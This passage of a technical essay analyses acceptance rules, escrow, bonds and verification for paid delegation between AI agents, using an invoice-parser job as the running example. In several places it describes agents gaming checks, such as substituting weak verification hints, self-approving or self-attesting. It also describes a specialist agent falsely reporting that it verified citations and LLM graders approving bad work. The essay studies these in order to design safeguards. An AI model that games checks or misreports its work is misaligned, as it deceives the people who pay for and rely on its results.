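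The delegatee sets the existing A2A states, and none of them records the delegator's verdict. The delegatee can even use "rejected", the state for turning a job down, after starting the work if it decides it can't or won't continue. A2A has no penalty for this.

In A2A, the delegator can ask to cancel a task, but a cancelled task doesn't show which of two promises the parties meant to end. Cancelling releases Parser Builder from its promise to deliver the parser. The delegator may also be trying to get out of its own promise to pay, which only Parser Builder can waive.

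An A2A task accepts no more messages once it is completed, so the verdict has to arrive before then. The A2A specification also warns against relying on messages to deliver critical information, and each agent decides which messages to keep in a task's history. Parser Builder should therefore deliver its evidence as an artifact, and both sides should keep their own copies of everything they sign.

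### MCP, AP2 and WS-Agreement

MCP is less suited to this than A2A. It describes a tool's inputs and outputs, and a client can log every call in the same way because all calls go through the same channel. But it has no concept of liability, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, and a tool call has no stage at which the parties agree on terms. MCP would be useful for the test itself, since a testing firm could offer a tool that takes a parser and returns a signed score.

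The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is better at recording what people have agreed to. Google developed it so that agents could make purchases, and in April 2026 it was donating the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops open standards, as Nawrocki reported in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (2026). AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signed authorizations called mandates. A purchase works roughly as follows:

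1. The merchant signs a checkout, which lists the goods and the price.
2. The buyer signs a checkout mandate, which approves the purchase, and a payment mandate, which approves the payment. Both contain the hash of the merchant's checkout.
3. The merchant and the payment processor check the mandates and return signed receipts.

In a dispute, anyone with these documents can recompute the hashes and confirm that the buyer paid for the same purchase it approved. If the buyer won't be present, it can sign an open mandate that names the agent's key and limits what the agent may buy. The agent then signs the final purchase, and the other parties check it against those limits. The agent must not present another open mandate until it has a signed rejection of the last one, so it can't use one approval for several purchases. A similar rule would stop a delegator from promising the same 100 dollars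 to two parser builders.

However, a mandate permits an agent to pay without committing it to do so. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limits, so the delegator's owner could forbid its agent to pay for a parser without a passing report. That would protect the owner from paying for bad work, but the agent could still refuse to pay Parser Builder for good work. Version 0.2 also does not specify how one agent passes a mandate to another or how to resolve disputes.

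WS-Agreement, which the Open Grid Forum published in 2007 for web services, is the closest of the three to a commitment. A provider publishes templates for the agreements it is willing to consider, and a customer fills one in and sends it as an offer. The agreement can include guarantees, each stating the party that owes it, the conditions under which it applies, a measurable target, and any penalty or reward. Customers can owe guarantees too, so the delegator's duty to pay could appear next to Parser Builder's duty to deliver. Each guarantee also has a state, which can be not yet determined, fulfilled or violated.

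The original version of WS-Agreement allowed the provider only to accept or reject an offer, and a 2011 addition introduced counter-offers. Its structure is still worth copying, although it relies on XML standards that few agent developers use today and leaves the parties to work out their own language for conditions.

| Protocol | What it can record | What the invoice agreement still needs |
|---|---|---|
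| A2A 1.0 | The request, the delegatee's progress and the delivered files | The terms and the delegator's verdict |
| MCP | The inputs and outputs of a tool | Terms, signatures and a verdict |
| AP2 0.2 | Who approved which purchase, and whether the payment succeeded | A test of the work and a duty to pay |
| WS-Agreement | Both sides' duties, targets and penalties | A link to today's agent protocols |

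### An illustrative extension for the invoice parser

The extension below is a hypothetical example. It combines A2A's messages, AP2's practice of signing one shared hash, and WS-Agreement's guarantees for both sides. `urn:example:acceptance:v1` is a placeholder for the web address that would identify a real extension.

Parser Builder first advertises the kinds of evidence it can supply. It adds this to the `capabilities` field of its card:

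```json
"extensions": [
  {
    "uri": "urn:example:acceptance:v1",
    "description": "Agrees on an acceptance rule before work starts.",
    "required": true,
    "params": {
      "evidenceTypes": ["signed-test-report"],
      "verifiers": ["tester.example"]
    }
  }
]
```

Parser Builder requires the extension because it doesn't want to work without a promise of payment. It therefore loses every customer whose software doesn't support the extension. AP2 likewise advises merchants to require its A2A extension.

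The delegator then sends a message that asks for a parser and proposes a rule. Suppose it asks for 198 correct invoices out of 200. A parser that is 99 percent accurate would pass only 68 percent of the time, leaving Parser Builder with an expected profit of about 8 dollars. Parser Builder opens a task, sets its state to "input required" and replies with a counter-offer of 196:

```json
{
  "agreementId": "invoice-parser-17",
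  "version": 2,
  "delegator": "buyer.example",
  "delegatee": "parserbuilder.example",
  "signBy": "2026-12-07T12:00:00Z",
  "deliverBy": "2026-12-11T17:00:00Z",
  "price": "100.00 USD",
  "evidence": {
    "type": "signed-test-report",
    "verifier": "tester.example",
    "verifierKey": "(the tester's public key)",
    "testProgram": "(hash of the test program)",
    "testData": "(hash of the 200 invoices and their answers)",
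    "minimumCorrect": 196,
    "attempts": 1
  },
  "onPass": "payment-due",
  "refuseWithinHours": 1,
  "ifSilent": "accepted",
  "nonce": "(a long random number)"
}
```

The lower pass mark brings Parser Builder's expected profit back to 35 dollars. The delegator should agree to it, because its expected gain rises from about 50 dollars to 72. The stricter rule would have made the delegator reject too many good parsers.

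Both sides put the rule into canonical form, as they would to sign an agent card, and compute its hash. Each then signs that hash:

```json
{
  "agreementHash": "(hash of version 2)",
  "signer": "parserbuilder.example",
  "signature": "(signature over the hash)"
}
```

The random number in the rule protects the parties' privacy. Without it, an outsider who saw the hash could work out the terms by hashing likely versions, such as ones with prices of 80, 90 and 100 dollars, until one matched. AP2 takes a similar precaution with its checkouts.

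Parser Builder changes the task's state to "working" once it has both signatures. When the parser is ready, it sends the parser to the testing firm, which already has the invoices. The firm runs the test and signs a report. Parser Builder then delivers the parser and the report together as one artifact:

```json
{
  "artifactId": "delivery-1",
  "name": "Invoice parser and test report",
  "extensions": ["urn:example:acceptance:v1"],
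  "parts": [
    {
      "url": "(where to download the parser)",
      "mediaType": "application/zip"
    },
    {
      "data": {
        "agreementHash": "(hash of version 2)",
        "parserHash": "(hash of the parser)",
        "correct": 197,
        "tested": 200,
        "completedAt": "2026-12-10T15:20:00Z",
        "signer": "tester.example",
        "signature": "(signature over the fields above)"
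      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The testing firm's signature covers the agreement and the parser as well as the score. VCAP, a draft protocol submitted to the IETF, has a similar rule for its verifiers.

Parser Builder doesn't mark the task as completed yet. It returns the state to "input required", which tells the delegator that a verdict is due and keeps the task open to receive it. The delegator answers:

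```json
{
  "agreementHash": "(hash of version 2)",
  "reportHash": "(hash of the test report)",
  "verdict": "accepted",
  "faults": [],
  "signer": "buyer.example",
  "signature": "(signature over the fields above)"
}
```

The delegator may refuse only if the report is late, the score is below 196, a signature is invalid, or a hash doesn't match. It has to list every fault at once, and if it doesn't reply within an hour, the work counts as accepted. The verdict therefore records what the evidence already shows and gives the delegator no new power over the outcome.

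Ordinary code should do all this checking. AP2 requires this for its own mandates, even when a language model runs the rest of the agent. The model can decide whether 196 is a fair pass mark, but it shouldn't compare the hashes, and a persuasive note from Parser Builder shouldn't be able to change the result.

### How the extension could fail

The most likely problem is an ambiguous test. A parser might return "1450" where the answer key has "1,450.00", and an invoice may show both an issue date and a delivery date. The rule contains the hash of the test program, so an answer counts as correct if that program accepts it. Parser Builder should therefore run the program on a few invoices of its own before signing. If the program has a time limit, it can give different results on a slower machine, so a more careful rule would also specify the software and hardware for the test.

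The manual is harder to cover. The two sides could add a fixed model grader's verdict as a second kind of evidence, but the company that hosts the model may change or withdraw it before Friday. The rule would then need a substitute, such as a particular human reader.

The rule has to specify which clock is used to determine whether the report is on time. The testing firm's timestamp is better than the time of arrival, because the delegator could otherwise take its server offline on Friday afternoon and claim that nothing came. The delegator could also prevent a pass by never handing over its invoices, so Parser Builder shouldn't sign until the testing firm confirms that it has files that match the hash. The rule also sets a deadline for signing, because whoever signs second could otherwise wait for a better deal.

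Changed versions cause less trouble. The hash covers the whole rule, so a signature on the first proposal doesn't count for the second. If Parser Builder's operator switches to a different model halfway through, the agreement still holds, because the test applies to the finished parser. A2A also requires a new address for any breaking change to the extension itself, and an agent that supports only version 1 must not treat a request for version 2 as one for version 1.

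The hashes in the test report stop Parser Builder from replaying an earlier customer's report or swapping parsers after the test, and the one-attempt limit prevents retries. A replay can also be accidental, as when the delegator's connection drops and it resends its proposal. A2A allows the receiving agent to recognize the duplicate but doesn't require it to, so the agent might open two tasks. Both tasks would contain the same agreement identifier, so the delegator would still owe only one payment.

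The most dangerous failure is a silent fallback, in which the two agents go ahead without any acceptance rule and one of them doesn't notice. An agent that doesn't support the extension can ignore the request for it, build a parser and mark the task completed. This can happen even when both agents support the extension, because the header that activates it has been renamed. An earlier version of A2A's *Extensions* guide called the header `X-A2A-Extensions`, and version 1.0 dropped the "X-". The documentation for A2UI, a format for user interfaces that agents generate, and for ADK, Google's toolkit for building agents, still uses the old name. An agent that looks only for the new header would treat a request with the old one as if the client hadn't asked for any extension.

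The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) reduces this risk by activating its AP2 extension only if both sides list it. A2A's headers don't provide that assurance, so the delegator should assume it has no agreement, and withhold its sample invoices, until it has Parser Builder's signature on the rule. Parser Builder shouldn't spend any of its 60 dollars until it has the delegator's signature.

Even if every message arrives and every hash matches, the delegator can receive a valid report with 197 correct invoices and reply "refused". Parser Builder would then have the signed rule, the signed report and the signed refusal, which together prove that the delegator broke its promise. But A2A has no way to make the delegator pay.

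## What makes the agreement hold once it is made?

Parser Builder can now prove that it earned the 100 dollars, but it might still not be paid. To prevent that, some mechanism has to release the money when the passing report arrives, whether or not the delegator wants to pay. The mechanism also has to protect the delegator from paying for a parser that never arrives. Computer scientists have studied this as the fair exchange problem since about 1980.

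### Why two parties can't do it alone

*Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, sets three requirements for a fair exchange. If both sides behave and both items match their descriptions, each side must get what it wanted. An honest side must always reach a definite end, either success or cancellation. If anyone cheats, no honest side may lose anything valuable.

Even and Yacobi proved in 1980 that two distrustful parties can't guarantee a fair exchange by themselves. Whatever order they send their messages in, one message must complete the delegator's usable parser. Parser Builder will send that message only after it has been paid, because afterwards it has nothing left to bargain with. But once it has been paid, Parser Builder can stop without sending the message, leaving the delegator without a usable parser.

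Splitting the job into ten instalments of 10 dollars limits what either side can lose at once. The last instalment still has the same problem, though, and a parser that is only nine-tenths finished may be worthless.

The two sides therefore need a third party. According to Pagnia and colleagues, both sides must know its procedure, and it must eventually answer every request. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed an "optimistic" protocol that calls on the third party only when somebody cheats or crashes. In one arrangement of this kind, Parser Builder encrypts the parser, locks the key so that only the third party can open it, and sends both to the delegator. The delegator pays, and Parser Builder sends the key. If Parser Builder doesn't send it, the delegator takes its proof of payment to the third party, which unlocks the key.

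The third party may then find that the file contains rubbish and be able to prove who cheated, but the money has already gone. Someone should therefore check the parser before payment, but the check can also be used to cheat. Pagnia and colleagues give the example of a buyer's test program that sends the buyer a copy of the goods and then reports a failure. The testing firm in the invoice example should therefore run the delegator's test program on a machine that can't send anything out.

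### A marketplace that holds the money

The most familiar third party is a marketplace that holds the payment in escrow. Stone (2026), in *VCAP*, describes how one could do this for agents. VCAP stands for Verified Commerce for Agent Protocols. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Version 02, from September 2026, is an individual submission by one author at the company SwarmSync.AI, and it has no standing as an internet standard. The invoice job would go like this:

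1. The delegator and Parser Builder negotiate through the marketplace. Each offer is accepted, declined or countered.
2. Once they agree, the marketplace sets aside the delegator's 100 dollars, and the escrow's status becomes "held".
3. Parser Builder delivers, and the marketplace asks a verifier to check the work.
4. The verifier returns a signed verdict. The signature covers the result, a hash of the verifier's evidence, the time, and the identifiers of the negotiation and the escrow.
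5. The marketplace checks the signature and changes the status to "released" or "refunded". Both are final, and the database must make the change in a single step so that two messages arriving together can't pay twice.

If the verifier doesn't answer within the default limit of 30 minutes, the money stays where it is and a human reviewer decides. This rule is sensible because neither side wins automatically by stalling the verifier. But Stone sets no deadline for the reviewer, and Parser Builder has already spent its 60 dollars. The draft also lists no next step for a verification that ends in an error.

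The larger weakness is in what the verifier checks. Stone lets the delegator attach optional "verification hints" to its request, such as a web page to visit and a phrase that must appear there. Parser Builder may suggest its own hints during the negotiation and send another set with the finished work. Nothing in the draft requires the last set to match what the two sides agreed. Parser Builder could deliver a broken parser with a page that contains the word "success", and ask the verifier to look for that word. It could also set a flag called `auto_approve`, which skips the automated check and relies on Parser Builder's own statement that it has done the job.

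The signed verdict doesn't reveal this kind of switch because it identifies the negotiation by number and contains no hash of the terms. A valid signature can therefore confirm that the work passed without showing which test it passed. A marketplace could fix this by storing the hash of the signed acceptance rule in VCAP's custom data field, ignoring hints that arrive with the delivery, and disabling `auto_approve`.

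The marketplace may also own the verifier. Stone acknowledges the conflict of interest and recommends, but doesn't require, that marketplaces support outside verifiers chosen by both sides. A marketplace that earns its fee only on completed sales would have a reason to approve doubtful work, and one that depends on a few large buyers would have a reason to reject good work.

A wrong rejection is hard to undo. When the verifier reports a failure, the marketplace refunds the delegator at once, and the refund is final. The draft requires marketplaces to have some procedure for contested results, but by the time Parser Builder uses it, the escrow is empty.

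### A program that holds the money

A smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain, can hold the money so that the parties don't need a company to do it. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form of escrow contract for Ethereum. It came out in February and was still a draft in late November.

Each job has a client, a provider and an evaluator. The client locks the payment in the contract, and the provider submits a reference to its work, such as a hash. From then on, only the evaluator can mark the job completed, which pays the provider, or rejected, which refunds the client. Neither party can appeal the decision. If the evaluator makes no decision before the job expires, anyone can trigger a refund to the client.

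This prevents the delegator from withdrawing the 100 dollars once the job is funded. But Crapis and colleagues let the client name itself as evaluator, which would leave the decision to pay with the delegator. Even with a neutral evaluator, Parser Builder may not be paid if the evaluator goes offline. The signed agreement treats silence as acceptance, while ERC-8183 refunds the client, so the two sides would need an evaluator that is certain to respond.

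The proposal's reference code lets an administrator replace a contract's code while the contract holds other people's money. The administrator can also raise the fees after Parser Builder has started work, because the code calculates them only at completion. Together, the fees can be as high as the whole price. Anyone who uses such a contract is trusting its administrator much as they would trust a marketplace. Other implementations can leave these powers out, so a delegatee should check for them before accepting a job.

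Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran the ERC-8183 escrow on a local test blockchain with three kinds of evaluator. The jobs were to hash documents, so every answer was clearly right or wrong. The scripted cases included evaluators that approved bad work, rejected good work or stayed silent.

| Who decides | Bad work paid for | Good work paid for |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator free to decide as it likes | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
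| An evaluator that can approve only work that passes a check | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The same check, which the provider can also trigger | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

The table shows what the contract allows, not how often real evaluators misbehave. The most useful result is in the last row. Half of the good work went unpaid even though the test was correct, because the provider had no way to get the test run. Letting the provider run it solved this. For the invoice parser, the evaluator should be a small program that accepts a report signed by the agreed testing firm, no matter who sends it. Parser Builder could then submit the report itself before the job expired.

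The contract still can't verify that the report is true. It can read only its own ledger and the data people send it, so it can check the testing firm's signature and compare hashes, but it can't open an invoice. Sun and colleagues show that good and bad work can produce the same record of approval and payment, so nobody can tell from that record alone whether the evaluator was right.

They demonstrated this with 120 answers to ordinary requests that people had already rated. Language models judged the answers, and the escrow issued payments or refunds. All 3,840 settlements followed the verdicts, but many of the verdicts were wrong. Qwen3.5 9B, one of the better small models, approved 19 of the 72 answers whose human ratings were too low for approval and failed to approve 19 of the 48 good ones. When the researchers used a program to extract scores from badly formatted verdicts, 91 refunds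 for lack of a verdict became 67 payments and 24 rejections. An agreement that relies on a model grader should therefore specify how to read the grader's verdict.

Few figures on real use are available. Noda (2026) writes in *ERC-8183*, a post on the blog of the blockchain company BlockEden, that agents had paid each other 3 million dollars through the Agent Commerce Protocol, the system that the ERC-8183 standard grew out of. BlockEden has services to sell, and the figure doesn't show how many payments followed a real check of the work. The operator of a similar system with 20,000 agents, writing in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, called the evaluator the place "where the real complexity lives" and reported constant pressure from fake identities. Another participant in the thread described a trial job worth one dollar. ERC-8183 has no dispute step, so its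 records can show how many jobs evaluators rejected but not how many of those rejections the providers thought unfair.

### Swapping a file for a payment

When a program can check the goods, cryptography can remove the need for an evaluator. The standard demonstration is the sale of a sudoku solution. Electric Coin Company's *Pay-to-sudoku Revisited* explains the method, called zero-knowledge contingent payment. The seller encrypts the solution, publishes a hash of the key, and gives the buyer a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted file contains a correct solution and that the hashed key will open it. The buyer then locks a payment on a blockchain, and the seller can collect it only by revealing the key. When the seller collects, the buyer reads the key from the blockchain and opens the file.

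Small details can break such a scheme. Some proof systems need somebody to generate shared parameters, and one version of the sudoku sale left this to the buyer. Princeton CITP's *Breaking, fixing, and extending zero-knowledge contingent payments* (2017) describes how a dishonest buyer could choose parameters that made the proof reveal part of the solution, and so get that part without paying. The attack did not defeat the original idea, which came from the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell.

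Parser Builder could sell its parser this way, with a proof of its test score, but proving how a program handled 200 PDF files would probably cost far more than the 4-dollar test.

FairSwap (Dziembowski, Eckey and Faust, 2018) requires a proof only if there is a dispute. The seller sends the encrypted file, the buyer locks its payment in a smart contract, and the seller reveals the key. The buyer then decrypts the file and runs the agreed check. If the check fails, the buyer sends the contract a short proof that points to one wrongly computed step. As in TrueBit, the contract recomputes only that step, then refunds the buyer. If the buyer doesn't complain in time, the contract pays the seller.

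Neither method contradicts the 1980 proof. *WI Is Not Enough* says smart contracts do without a trusted party by "assuming trust in the currency system". The methods also help only when a program can decide whether the goods are right, which it can't do for most of the manual.

Services that an agent performs on request need a different method, since there is no finished file to encrypt. Many agents pay for these services through x402, a standard for attaching a cryptocurrency payment to a web request. Sun and colleagues tested x402 with planned failures and found that services sometimes went unpaid if the customer was to pay after the work, while customers who paid first sometimes got nothing. *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a trusted execution environment to make the payment final only if the service has run correctly and delivered its result.

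*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examined four agent payment protocols, including x402 and AP2, in 86 test cases. It found that steps that were each valid could together produce inconsistent results, for example after a retry or when two sessions ran at once.

### Acceptance unless challenged

Some checks are too expensive to run every time. Suppose the only good check of a job is a 30-dollar human audit. The parties can instead agree to accept the work unless someone challenges it within, say, a day. The delegatee posts a bond and loses both the bond and the payment if a challenge succeeds. If only three jobs in ten get an audit, the average audit cost per job falls from 30 dollars to 9.

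Whether this deters cheating depends on the size of the bond and the chance of getting caught. Honest work on the 100-dollar job earns a profit of 40 dollars, while junk costs a cheat only 10 dollars to produce. If the chance of catching it is p and the bond is B, the cheat's expected profit is

100 × (1 − p) − p × B − 10.

Honest work pays better when this is below 40, which means

p > 50 / (100 + B).

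With a 10-dollar bond, someone has to catch about 46 percent of the worthless work for the agreement to hold. If they catch only 30 percent, the bond has to exceed about 67 dollars, two thirds of the price of the job.

This assumes that the delegatee can do the work honestly. Some bidders can't, so they compare cheating with earning nothing. To deter them, the expected profit from submitting junk must be negative, which takes a much larger bond.

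| Chance of catching junk | Bond that makes honest work pay better | Bond that makes junk lose money |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | over 150 | over 350 |
| 30% | over 67 | over 200 |
| 40% | over 25 | over 125 |
| 50% | any | over 80 |
| 90% | any | any |

Better detection is usually more cost-effective than a larger bond. The 4-dollar invoice test catches about 97 percent of the parsers that are only 95 percent accurate, so the delegator should run it every time. Large bonds also shut out honest newcomers, since an operator with 100 jobs in progress and a 67-dollar bond on each has 6,700 dollars tied up.

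Mistakes by the judge raise the required bond further. If 30 percent of jobs are checked, and the check always catches junk but wrongly fails one good delivery in 20, the bond has to exceed about 75 dollars instead of 67, because honest delegatees sometimes lose theirs too.

The delegator needs a reason not to challenge every delivery. If the check wrongly rejects a good parser 5 percent of the time, a delegator that always challenges gets its 100 dollars back in one case out of 20 and keeps the parser. A deposit of about 5.30 dollars, which the delegator loses if the challenge fails, makes this unprofitable. The deposit has to be larger if a successful challenger also receives the other side's bond.

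Some schemes try to do without a judge by making both sides put up deposits. In NashX, as *FileBounty* (2020) describes it, buyer and seller each deposit more than the trade is worth, and any default can destroy all the deposits. This allows extortion. If each side has deposited 150 dollars and the delegator already has the parser, the delegator can threaten to let the deposits be destroyed unless Parser Builder hands back half the price. Carrying out the threat would also cost the delegator 150 dollars, but Parser Builder can't be sure the delegator is bluffing, and the threat would be quite credible from a program that always carries out its threats.

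### Why a verifier may not bother to check

All of these calculations need somebody to do the checking, and checking is a cost that the verifier would rather avoid.

As in TrueBit, checkers lose interest once cheating becomes rare. If outsiders may challenge any delivery and keep the cheat's 67-dollar bond when they are right, a 4-dollar check pays only while more than about 6 percent of deliveries are junk. Challenges alone therefore can't reduce cheating to zero. TrueBit addresses this by planting errors. The two sides could also draw the jobs to be audited at random, the same way they drew the test invoices, so that nobody can decide afterwards that an audit isn't worth the money.

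A hired verifier is similarly tempted to skip the work. If the testing firm gets $5 per job and spends $4 on the test, it makes $1 by running the test and $5 by signing "197 correct" without opening the parser. ERC-8183's reference code makes this worse by paying the evaluator's fee only when the evaluator approves the job. With a $5 fee, a testing firm that runs the test and rejects a bad parser loses $4. The two sides should pay the firm the same amount for either verdict, outside the contract if necessary.

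They can also check the testing firm by secretly sending it parsers known to be bad. Suppose one job in 50 is such a parser, and the firm loses a deposit each time it approves one. Skipping a test saves the firm 4 dollars but costs it one fiftieth of the deposit on average, so a deposit above 200 dollars makes honest testing the better choice. At 5 dollars each, the planted jobs add about 10 cents to the cost of every real one.

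Bribery calls for a separate calculation. Sun and colleagues consider a cheat that gains g dollars if t evaluators approve its work. Each evaluator has posted a bond of b dollars and loses it with probability q for a false approval. Buying the approvals doesn't pay if

b > g / (t × q).

A delegatee with a junk parser stands to gain 100 dollars if the parser is approved. If half of all false approvals are detected, a single testing firm needs a bond of more than 200 dollars on that job to make a false approval unprofitable. If three firms must all approve, each needs a bond of about 67 dollars. An evaluator without a bond risks only its future business, and a newly registered one has little business to lose.

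The condition assumes that someone can prove an approval was false, which is much harder for a verdict on the manual than for the invoice test. It also covers only evaluators that take money. Several honest ones may share a blind spot, and larger bonds won't fix that. Sun and colleagues give the number of independent evaluators that n correlated ones are worth as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5, five evaluators are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. The voting rule matters as well. Adding a third model to a pair of graders cut approvals of poor answers from 17 to 13 when all three had to agree, but raised them to 34 when a majority was enough.

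Little of this protection exists in practice yet. Participants in the *ERC-8183* thread have proposed that evaluators post stakes and be assigned semi-randomly, so that a client can't pick a friendly one. An evaluator service announced there was running on a test network and didn't yet require a stake.

### What the law adds

Escrow and bonds can't undo a forged report, and they help little if the escrow operator disappears with the money. In those cases, the injured side needs a court and a person or firm it can hold to what the software agreed to.

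In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act largely settles whether electronic agents can form a contract. Under section 14, the agents of two parties can do so even if no human knew about or reviewed what they did. Every state except New York has adopted the act, and New York has its own statute on electronic signatures. The act dates from 1999, when such agents followed fixed rules. It applies only between parties that have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from their conduct. Ordinary law still governs the content of the contract.

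In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has no force until a country enacts it. It would prevent courts from refusing to recognize a contract merely because no human was involved in forming it. It attributes an automated system's actions according to whatever procedure the parties agreed on or, if they agreed on none, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An optional provision prevents the other party from relying on an action that it knew, or should have known, the system's user could not reasonably have expected. So if somebody tricks the delegator's agent into offering 10,000 dollars for a parser, Parser Builder may not be able to hold the delegator to that, though an offer of 120 dollars would probably stand.

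Courts have already faced a dispute of this kind. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led a trading firm's program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the reversal broke Quoine's contract with the firm. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew and believed when writing the program. That approach suits software with fixed rules, but it is much harder to apply to a language model that drafts a counter-offer its operator did not foresee.

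For the invoice job, the most valuable thing a court could order is payment of the 100 dollars, and Parser Builder has unusually good evidence for it because both sides signed the terms. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of online shops, points out that payment protocols sign the transaction but not the decision behind it, so the only record of the terms an agent saw may be the agent's own. If Parser Builder walked away, a court would be unlikely to make it write a parser and would more likely award damages, such as the extra 30 dollars if the delegator had to pay somebody else 130.

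The bonds are easier to challenge in court. Courts in the United States and other common-law countries may refuse to enforce a sum far out of proportion to the harm or to the interest it protects. When cheating is caught, the delegator may have lost only a day and the 4 dollars it spent on the test, which makes a 67-dollar bond look like a penalty. A smart contract would take the bond anyway, and Parser Builder would have to sue to get it back. The agreement should therefore explain the amount, for example by stating that checks catch only about 30 percent of bad work.

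A buyer may still have a claim after paying. Under the sales law that nearly all US states share, a buyer who doesn't reject goods within a reasonable time has accepted them, but can still claim for defects if it gives prompt notice. Courts disagree about when custom software counts as goods. If the two sides want a passing report to bar every later claim except fraud, they need to write that into the rule.

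The signed rule in the invoice example would also need the two firms' names in place of `buyer.example` and `parserbuilder.example`. It should also state which country's law applies and who hears disputes.

Even then, few firms will sue over 100 dollars, since one hour of a lawyer's time can cost more than the parser. Suing makes more sense against a marketplace that has withheld payment for 500 parsers, or a testing firm that has sold false reports to many customers. Parser Builder can't sue a delegator known only by a blockchain address, so it shouldn't start work for such a customer until the full 100 dollars is in escrow.

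## What happens to the agreement when the work is passed on?

Suppose Parser Builder is weak at reading tables, where many invoices show the total due. It hires another agent, Table Reader, to write that part of the parser for 25 dollars. Its other costs fall to 35 dollars, so it still spends 60 in total. The delegator has never dealt with Table Reader. The three now form a delegation chain, a series of agents in which each passes part of its task to the next.

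Only the delegator and Parser Builder have signed the acceptance rule, so it gives Table Reader no claim on the delegator's 100 dollars and no duty to get 196 invoices right. Table Reader owes only what it has agreed with Parser Builder, under a second rule that the delegator may never see.

### Why the same rule isn't strict enough

Parser Builder might copy the delegator's rule and require Table Reader's module to find the right total in at least 196 of 200 tables. Suppose the module gets exactly 196 right, and Parser Builder's own code then misreads the date on one of those 196 invoices. The finished parser scores 195, so Parser Builder fails the delegator's rule and earns nothing, even though Table Reader has met its own rule and earned 25 dollars.

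The copied rule uses up the whole error allowance before Parser Builder has made any mistakes of its own. The table assumes that Parser Builder's code for the supplier and date is right on 99.5 percent of invoices, that errors are independent, and that Parser Builder has already paid for the module.

| Accuracy of the module | Module passes with 196 of 200 | Module passes with 198 of 200 | Finished parser passes the delegator's test | Parser Builder's expected profit |
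|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | over 99% | 92% | 95% | 35 |
| 98% | 63% | 24% | 44% | −16 |

Parser Builder therefore needs stronger evidence from Table Reader than it must give the delegator. Requiring 198 correct tables screens out most of the weaker modules. The tables also have to resemble those in the delegator's invoices.

If Table Reader won't accept a stricter rule, Parser Builder has to bear any loss caused by the difference between the two rules. With a 98 percent accurate module, it would need about 136 dollars to break even, but the delegator is offering 100. It should therefore settle terms with Table Reader before agreeing to the delegator's rule, while it can still ask for a lower pass mark or find another supplier.

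Timing can cause a mismatch too. If Table Reader delivers on Wednesday and Parser Builder has an hour to object, Parser Builder owes the 25 dollars before the delegator runs its test on Thursday. Parser Builder could offer to pay only if the delegator pays, but Table Reader would then bear the risk of mistakes in code it didn't write. If Parser Builder's own code were only 98 percent accurate, Table Reader would go unpaid 37 percent of the time even if its module were flawless.

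### Small error rates add up

Table Reader might in turn hire an agent that extracts text from scans. The chain then has three checks: Table Reader's check of the scanning agent, Parser Builder's check of Table Reader, and the delegator's test. If each wrongly rejects 5 percent of good work, and the mistakes are independent, good work gets through all three with probability 0.95³, or about 86 percent.

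This matters most to the agent at the bottom of the chain. Suppose the scanning agent spends $9 on a job that pays $10. If it is paid once its work passes Table Reader's check, it makes 50 cents on average. If it is paid only once the work passes all three checks, it loses 43 cents on average and should decline the job.

A second attempt on fresh samples after each rejection would raise the 86 percent to about 99, but retries also help bad work pass.

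*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) rates a delegation chain by its weakest agent. That is a sensible way to decide what a chain may do, because it stops a highly rated agent from passing its privileges to an unqualified one. But the rating would be too high as an estimate of the chain's reliability, because the stronger agents can fail too.

### Checking someone else's checking

Tomašev and colleagues describe verification along a chain as recursive. Parser Builder checks Table Reader's work, builds it into the parser, and passes the signed attestations up with the finished parser. The delegator then checks Parser Builder's own work and, separately, whether Parser Builder checked Table Reader properly. For progress reports, Parser Builder would sign a summary such as "sub-task 2 completed, quality score 0.87".

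In the second check, the delegator looks at a signed attestation from Table Reader. That seems to be the wrong signature, since it shows what Table Reader claimed about its own work. The delegator needs a report from whoever tested the module that names the test and includes the module's hash.

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026), a protocol for agent identity, makes this distinction. By default, a record of completed work is the agent's own report. The agent that ordered the work can countersign the record after checking it, or an outside verifier can add an attestation. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) proposes similar labels for results, from "unverified" to "human verified", along with a list of the agents that handled them. But a label is only as reliable as whoever applied it. For example, Parser Builder could mark a module as verified without opening it.

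De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026) give an example in *RAILS* in which an assistant hires a specialist agent to draft a contract. The specialist reports that it has checked every legal citation, but one of the cases doesn't exist. Their scheme would compare the report with a receipt from a citations database and withhold payment if the evidence was weaker than the parties had agreed to accept. They acknowledge that a verifier can lie about which evidence it looked at, and that audits can detect a pattern of such lies but not a single one.

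A delegator that relies on Parser Builder's report trusts that Parser Builder ran the test it describes on the module it delivered, using tables that were hard enough. The delegator must also trust that Table Reader is a separate agent, because Parser Builder could create a second key and sign both sides of the report. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify how Parser Builder monitors its suppliers. This would help, but the delegator would have to trust the certifier, and a certificate can't show that Parser Builder followed its procedure this time.

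The delegator doesn't need any of this to check the parser's accuracy. Its own test covers the whole program, including the module, so it can ignore Parser Builder's opinion of Table Reader. Reports from further down the chain are useful for learning things the test can't show, such as whether Table Reader kept copies of confidential invoices, and for working out who caused a failure.

### Signed records of who did what

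After a failure, the delegator may want to know which agent produced a faulty file and whether Parser Builder hired that agent. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) uses a separate kind of evidence for each question.

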